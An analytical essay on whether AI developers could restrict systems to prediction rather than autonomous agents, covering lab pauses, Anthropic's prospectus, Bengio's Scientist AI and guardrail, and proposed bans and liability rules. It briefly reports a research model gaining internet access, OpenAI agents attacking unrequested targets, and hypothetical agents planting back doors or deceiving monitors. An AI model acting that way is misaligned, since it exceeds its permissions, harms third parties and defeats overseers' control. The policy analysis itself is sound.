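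Anthropic's current policy lets the company cite the risks from rivals' systems as a reason to go ahead, but more people must approve a case that relies heavily on them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. In such a case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report.

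OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. A company can evidently stop an expensive activity when something goes wrong, even while competing with rivals.

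But both pauses applied to building new models. OpenAI kept selling agents throughout, and it announced Dots at the end of September, during the second pause. A rival can't win many customers in eleven days from a company that is still selling all its products, so OpenAI lost far less business from these pauses than it would from restricting itself to prediction.

Anthropic lost a customer over a narrower refusal. It would not let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. The courts have so far disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. Anthropic warns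 in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

Here a buyer punished a company for holding back, the opposite of the charge in the two-firm game. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still more than tripled between the start of the year and the third quarter, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. A company can apparently refuse one use of autonomous AI and still prosper, as long as it sells agents for nearly everything else.

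### The prospectus on slowing down alone

Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence of how far a company will hold back on its own, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. According to Sharma, the company tests each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, it may delay a release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an essayist's close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will carry out the rest of its plan for slower progress only if the whole industry joins in. According to the essay, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop", that is, use AI to build better AI.

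Its chief executive takes much the same position in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps. Anthropic committed to only the first, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second, common limits on the pace of progress, needs the cooperation of other companies in democratic countries, and the third needs the cooperation of other governments, including authoritarian ones.

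None of this proposes to stop selling agents. It concerns how quickly the models behind them improve.

Shareholders are not the main obstacle to Anthropic holding back. The cover of its prospectus states that it is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its owners' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so investors who dislike a costly delay would find it hard to remove the people responsible.

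Sharma suggests that finance chiefs should model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch, to find out which bills would continue and whether the company could pay them. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough version of this. Its operating costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so it could survive a quarter with no revenue. Delaying one model would cost far less, because customers would go on paying for the existing ones. Its long-term commitments of $895 billion are harder to meet without growth. Customers might also leave during the delay and not come back, and the company can't insure against that with cash.

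### Reactors, vaccines and cloned genes

People have given up valuable technologies before. The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, out of concern for harm to others. The group has investigated three of these cases in detail, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value at stake.

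Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost perhaps a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and environmental groups have opposed even small experiments, so nobody has shown that it is safe. Opponents then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to experiment.

Nuclear power is another case. Italy banned it, and safety regulation in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants being built, the industry had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which further discouraged construction. The third case is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. These trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but ethics boards rarely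 allow them. Boards are blamed if a trial they approve goes badly and get little credit if it goes well.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, is closer to a voluntary pause by AI companies. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for the riskier experiments.

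The moratorium lasted about seven months, and it came before any industry existed to oppose it. Genentech, the first major company to use the method, opened in 1976. A year later, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but by then the government had set rules, and an agency that gave out grants enforced them.

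| Case | Who had to hold back | Would others notice a breach? | Who would have profited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Usually, because scientists publish their results | Hardly anyone yet |
| Geoengineering | Governments and research groups | Yes, at any useful scale | The whole world a little, no single seller much |
| Nuclear power | Power companies in one country | Yes, from the building site | Power companies, and the public through cleaner air |
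| Challenge trials | Drug companies | Yes, when they applied for approval | Mostly the public |
| AI agents | A few leading developers and everyone who builds on their models | For products on sale, yes; for use inside a company, often not | The seller |

AI differs most in the last column. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives uncertainty about who could have captured the value as the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. A cooler planet might be worth trillions, but nobody can charge the world for it, whereas a company that sells an agent gets paid the same month.

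Professional norms accounted for much of the restraint in these cases, and they were strongest where the profession was small and the technology was new. They can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. AI research is already extensive and many people's careers depend on it, so AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well for AI.

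The group also notes that a data centre training a dangerous AI may look just like one updating a search engine. A restriction to prediction is easier to check, at least in products, because any subscriber can see whether a chatbot has started taking actions such as buying train tickets.

None of these cases involved one company holding back for years while its direct competitors sold the same thing. Either scientists acted together or a regulator bound every firm in the country. Italy comes closest, since it gave up nuclear power while neighbouring France kept building reactors. But Italy could import electricity from France, and French reactors could not take over Italy's other industries, whereas an AI company that gives up agents has neither protection.

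### What caution can earn

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the two-firm picture overlooks forces that work in the other direction, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has seen similar effects among customers and in the media.

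In the game, this adds a reward to the top row. If hiring better researchers is worth 5 a year to a careful firm, holding back earns 15 against a cautious rival and 9 against a bold one, more than deploying earns in either case. Skilled AI researchers are scarce enough for such a reward to matter. Staff can also pressure their employer from inside, or leave. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%.

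The evidence for the hiring effect is mostly Amodei's word, though even CA23, a critical assessment, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that his approach works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

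The practices that have spread this way also cost little compared with the profits from agents. A rival can copy a testing procedure without withdrawing any product. No recruit has yet persuaded a leading AI company to withdraw its agents.

Buyers who pay for trust can support a cautious seller more directly. Anthropic's large customers still get a product that asks before it acts, and hospitals pay for software that leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. But part of this reward depends on being different. Suppose buyers pay a cautious firm an extra 5 only when its rival is bold. Holding back then earns more than being bold against a bold rival (9 versus 7), but less against a cautious one (10 versus 14), so the market ends up with one firm of each kind. This protects a prediction-only niche for careful buyers, while agents stay on the market for everyone else.

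To do more than that, the leading companies would have to act together, and they are few enough to try. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, as Buntz reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). Its conditions were that its peers around the world agreed and that someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). When Amodei called for slower progress in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI co-founder Elon Musk backed him, but it was unclear how far the companies would go, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026).

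Antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing to hold back. Two firms that agree to keep a product off the market, and so earn 10 each instead of 7, look a lot like a cartel, even if their reason is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

An agreement among American companies would also leave out China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

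## What could make restriction to prediction hold?

If one company gives up agents on its own, it loses customers to its rivals, and the leading companies have not agreed to give them up together. A restriction to prediction might last longer if governments banned autonomy or made it expensive, or if predictors could do more of what people now want from agents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, is trying to build such a predictor.

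### An AI that only explains

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their design Scientist AI. One part, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well, and less if it takes longer to state:

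```
weight of a theory    ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(-length in bits)
probability of answer = sum of weight × P(answer | question, theory)
```

The weights add up to 1. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the outset, so it has to explain the data much better to become as likely as the shorter theory.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder on a company's computer. One theory, with a weight of 95%, is that the folder holds old copies and deleting it would do no harm. Another, with a weight of 5%, is that it holds the only copy of the accounts, in which case the chance of serious harm is 90%. The Scientist AI reports a 4.5% chance of serious harm (5% × 90%), while a program that used only the more likely theory would report zero.

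Bengio and colleagues think an AI can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, some means of acting and goals of its own. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the output to probabilities and tries to prevent goals from forming. Developers would train the AI on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after somebody reads an answer. It would keep no memory between questions.

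Another precaution is to train the model to distinguish what people wrote from what is true. If it reads that a bank is safe, it learns that somebody wrote this, and has to estimate separately whether it is true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares current models to actors trained to imitate or please people, and the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

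A forecast can still affect events if people believe it. A prediction that a bank will fail may start a run that makes the bank fail. The proposed remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

The design could also choose experiments, which Gwern listed as one of the advantages of agents. It would look for the test most likely to separate the competing theories, and a person would run it and add the result to the data. For the glue, it would suggest a test at 50 degrees. This would avoid nearly all the unnecessary tests, but the system would still have to wait for a technician to run each one it suggested.

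### Why companies build agents instead

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons companies pursue agents despite the danger. Private investors supply most of the money for AI research, and they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion. Companies compete for that value and countries for military advantage, and both rivalries favour more autonomous systems. Developers also want to think well of themselves, which makes it easier to overlook the risks. A few people would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI.

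Bengio said at Davos that agents were where companies could "make the fast buck", according to Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. A better predictor would weaken that commercial motive only if it earned comparable sums. It would not weaken other motives, such as a general's fear that the enemy's drones will react faster.

The paper proposes three uses for a Scientist AI. It could help researchers form and test hypotheses. It could also act as a guardrail, checking what another AI proposes to do and blocking actions that are too likely to cause harm. Finally, it could help people work out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, without trusting advice from an agent that might hide a back door in its successor. Only the research tool competes with agents, because a guardrail is useful only when there are agents to check, and the third use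 may lead people to build one.

The paper also concedes Tallinn's old point that a user could turn such a predictor into an agent by running it in a loop. Guardrails might catch some of this, but Bengio and colleagues write that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

### A proof and a budget

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. Its main result so far is a mathematical one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

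```
chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

When all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

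They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to call many dangerous actions safe in a coordinated way, and very few possible predictors would happen to do that. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but they aren't measurements, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the values of C and R in a real system.

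The proof also doesn't cover much of what worries buyers, including deliberate misuse, prompt injection, agents built on top of the predictor, and mistakes caused by too little data. The step that separates facts from claims in the training text has no finished algorithm, only a list of requirements. LawZero's conclusion from the proof, that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, may be right within the theory, but customers will compare the accuracy of a finished product with that of the best commercial models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

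LawZero started with US$30 million from philanthropists and had raised more than US$35 million after a Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, the largest sum (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for a Berlin office and computing capacity in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

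C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million, is about what Anthropic spends on computing in two days at the rate Sacra estimates for the third quarter of 2026. LawZero may not need to match such spending if its method uses data more efficiently, but according to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. LawZero doesn't need to earn a return because it is a non-profit, but that doesn't make computing cheaper. It chose that status to insulate itself from governments as well as markets, according to Riehl, but two governments are now by far its largest backers.

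### A predictor that sells to agents

LawZero wants to offer the guardrail as its first product. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes it as a tool that could attach to existing commercial models. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio explained that the guardrail needs no agency because judging whether an action would harm people is just a prediction. He also argued that a deceptive agent would be a bad monitor, so the guardrail should be a different kind of system from the one it monitors.

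A guardrail might sell because it lowers the cost of a review, c in the break-even rule. If checking an action takes as much computing as choosing it, checking every action doubles the computing bill. But Anthropic found that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions appeared irreversible, and checking only those would add less than 1% to the bill, provided that identifying them took little computing.

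A guardrail's false alarms could cost more than the computing needed to run it. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions but also 1% of harmless ones. It then blocks about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one. If reviewing each blocked action takes $10 worth of a person's time, stopping one harmful action costs about $1,000. A bank would pay that to stop a fraudulent transfer, but someone whose agent orders groceries would probably switch the guardrail off.

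Anthropic already includes its own automated check with its agents, so an outside seller's check would also have to be much better or more trusted. An independent check could still be worth paying for, especially if an insurer or regulator won't accept a developer's judgement of its own product. A LawZero team member told The Logic that they would celebrate even if other models became so safe that nobody bought theirs. LawZero is a non-profit, and a company whose revenue depends on guardrails cannot take the same view.

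LawZero would sell only probabilities, but using them as a guardrail for agents hardly counts as a restriction to prediction, because the customer's software can block or release an action without anyone reading the probability. The more reliable the guardrail, the fewer human reviewers its customers need. One seller could therefore stick to prediction and prosper while its product made the rest of the market more autonomous. Agents with a guardrail may still be much safer than agents without one. Bengio is open about this direction in *Introducing LawZero*, where he hopes eventually to use the same foundation to design safe agents.

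### What the proposed bans would forbid

The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) makes a detailed case for tool AI, a term he uses more broadly than Karnofsky did. Aguirre sees the danger in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so an AI that lacks at least one of the three can count as a tool. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would remain legal under his proposal.

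He would forbid training any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, or running one at more than 10^20 operations per second, until countries agree to lift the caps. The training cap is about 50 times the usual outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Below the caps, developers of a system strong in all three properties would need government approval before training it and would have to show that its risks stay within strict bounds. Nobody can yet show this convincingly for a very capable general agent, so the rule could act as a ban for now. Systems strong in one or two properties would face lighter rules.

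In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before they sell a product, as drug companies do. The standards would forbid general AI unless its makers could show that they can control it, but would allow tools for purposes such as medicine and science. They would also allow any agent that met them, so whether they kept companies from selling agents would depend on what governments accept as proof of control.

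*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, ranks AI systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the software does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between set paths, calls functions, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose developing only the highest level, because risks to people grow as users hand over more control.

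By that test, a shopping agent that can spend money through a fixed set of functions stays below the threshold, even if nobody approves its purchases. A chatbot that writes code to measure a chart ranks near the top of the scale, even though its customer receives only an answer. Whether it crosses the threshold depends on whether running the code in a closed environment counts as a limit. The paper is an appeal to developers rather than a draft law, but a legislator who used its definition would have to settle that question first.

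None of the three would limit all AI to prediction. Bengio and colleagues wouldn't either, since they think people might operate narrow agents safely if those agents' abilities were limited enough.

### Acting, ability and use

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates particular uses. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, decide on credit or manage critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The law doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The exception is software that remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses are exempt.

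The duty therefore doesn't depend on whether a system is a tool or an agent. It applies to a program that only scores job applicants, but not to an agent that does somebody's shopping. It was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to delay it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety checks, such as toys and lifts.

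In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of the listed "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The bill mainly restricts capability. It would ban a superintelligent system that only answered questions but allow a mediocre agent without a precursor trait, even if that agent lost all its owner's money. If the precursor traits are as broad as the headline suggests, the bill would remove many agents from the market, along with chatbots that run on the same models.

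International rules on autonomous weapons could stop some AI products from acting on their predictions. Governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to begin drafting such rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a rule could allow software to recommend a target but require a person to decide on the attack. The agreement itself doesn't prohibit anything. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding.

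### Making autonomy cost more

A government could also leave agents legal and make their owners pay for the harm. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would let the victim claim full damages from any one of the companies responsible.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its actions, and each mistake costs the agent's owner $200 and other people $1,800. A reviewer who checks every action catches 70% of the mistakes, and each check costs $5. Without liability, a check saves the owner $1.40 on average, so the reviewer isn't worth paying for. If the owner has to pay for all the damage, a check saves $14 on average, so the owner keeps the reviewer. Once the error rate falls below about 0.36%, a check saves less than $5 even with full liability,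 and the owner will drop the reviewer. Liability therefore delays autonomy until agents are reliable enough, but it doesn't permanently restrict AI to prediction.

Europe will soon introduce a weaker form. Under a revised directive for products sold after December 9, 2026, makers of software, including AI, must compensate people for injuries and some other losses caused by defects, even if the maker was careful. The victim generally has to show that the product was defective. The same rule applies to tools and agents.

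Liability has less effect on the worst accidents because a company can't pay more than it owns. A firm worth $1 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage has to consider only 1% of it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. If an accident that cost $1 million had a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing $50 billion, the court might add $50 million, which the company would pay while it still existed. Courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, which is difficult.

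Weil also supports compulsory insurance, partly because insurers have a reason to inspect what they cover. But some insurers already exclude generative AI from coverage. If the law required insurance for agents and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would act as a ban until insurers chose to offer cover.

Taxes don't depend on lawsuits to work. A charge of a few dollars on each unreviewed payment would make human approval cheaper than skipping it, though firms could avoid the charge by having someone click "yes" without reading. A simpler step would be to stop taxing reviewers more heavily than the software that replaces them. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective US tax rate is above 25% on labour and about 5% on software and equipment. Equal rates would make reviewers more competitive without anyone having to define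 an agent.

A government can also set conditions as a buyer. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires American agencies to keep suitable human oversight of AI in high-impact uses. Such rules don't need a new regulator, and suppliers may build the same controls for other customers. But the government can also use its buying power to press suppliers to allow more autonomy, as it did when Anthropic refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons.

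### Would the rules work?

The proposals differ most in whether a regulator could enforce them and whether one country could start alone:

| Measure | Can a regulator tell what it covers? | Does it bind someone who adds a scaffold to a downloaded model? | Would other countries follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps and approvals | Computing yes, autonomy with difficulty | Approvals and liability could, but small users stay far below the caps | Caps need the main chip-owning countries |
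| Tegmark's standards | Only with an agreed test of control | Sellers yes, private users hardly | Perhaps, if each fears losing control |
| Mitchell and colleagues' limit | Partly, from the program code | Only if they accept it | No government needs to, since it is voluntary |
| EU oversight duty | Yes, by use | Yes, for high-risk business uses | Foreign firms must comply to sell in the EU |
| US superintelligence bill | Depends on tests for each trait | Hard to enforce on existing copies | Not without agreements abroad |
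| Weapons rules | Hard, because an update can remove approval | States could be bound, armed groups hardly | Major powers resist binding rules |
| Liability and insurance | Yes, because courts start from the harm | Yes, if victims can find them and they can pay | One country can start alone |
| Tax on unreviewed actions | Only with reliable records | Businesses perhaps, private users hardly | Some might, but others could attract the business |
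| Procurement rules | Yes, through contracts and audits | Yes, if they supply the government | One country can start alone |

Checking for human approval is harder than checking whether a product acts at all, because an approval button shows only that someone could have refused the action. An inspector could slip wrong actions into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, which would measure d in the break-even rule. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-ray screens.

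Some predictions in effect determine the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score, as the German agency SCHUFA does for lenders, counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score to grant or refuse a loan. SCHUFA's scores were only predictions, so a law that exempted all prediction-only products would have exempted them, even though in practice they determined who could borrow.

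Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. Bengio points out that users can delete the lines of code that contain safety conditions, or retrain the model to remove its caution. They can then use Auto-GPT's method without an account at an AI company. Aguirre's speed cap wouldn't prevent this. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so reaching the cap would take about 100,000 chips, while a small firm can run an agent on eight.

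The law can still hold that firm responsible. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the maker's duties. The new liability directive exempts free software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for defects. People using AI privately have far fewer duties. These rules may be enough for the ordinary market, since most of the money comes from businesses that courts can find, but they would not be enough if a single careless or malicious user could cause a catastrophe.

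Governments would also have to trust each other. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution to the race between companies and countries, and in September 2026 Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). A restriction to prediction would be harder to check than a missile count, because inspectors can't see from outside a data centre whether its models wait for approval. Aguirre's training cap would be easier to check, because 100,000 chips running at 40% of full speed would need more than nine months to reach it, and a project of that size is hard to hide.

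Tegmark expects less need for trust because he thinks the United States and China would each adopt strict standards out of self-interest, to avoid losing control to a machine. This could work for superintelligence if both governments believe it is dangerous. The argument is less convincing for office agents, because each mistake usually hurts one customer and a country that allows the agents may gain a trade advantage. Governments talked for 13 years before deciding to draft weapons rules, which suggests that they agree slowly even when the danger is easy to picture.

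### The price of doing without

A ban on agents would keep some work more expensive than it could be, and might delay cures. The possible loss is very high in Sytsma's model for RAND, though the model assumes that agents do what people want. This objection is strongest against a rule that limits all AI to prediction, because even harmless errands would then need a person.

Aguirre and Tegmark argue that most of what people hope for from AI doesn't require a system that combines all three dangerous properties. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without running a laboratory, and narrow agents can drive cars. Bengio and colleagues add that a Scientist AI could propose theories and experiments while people carry out the tests. They also hope that countries will agree on limits more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits safely.

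This answer works well for research where a few well-chosen experiments settle a question. It is weaker where progress needs thousands of quick trials, or where the benefit is saved labour, as in much programming and office work. Allowing narrow agents could recover some of the lost benefits, but each exception moves the rule further from a restriction to prediction. Supporters can also reply that a ban may only delay the benefits, because a later government can lift it once someone shows how to control general agents. A patient who needs the cure sooner would still miss out, but a catastrophe caused by an uncontrolled agent might be impossible to reverse.
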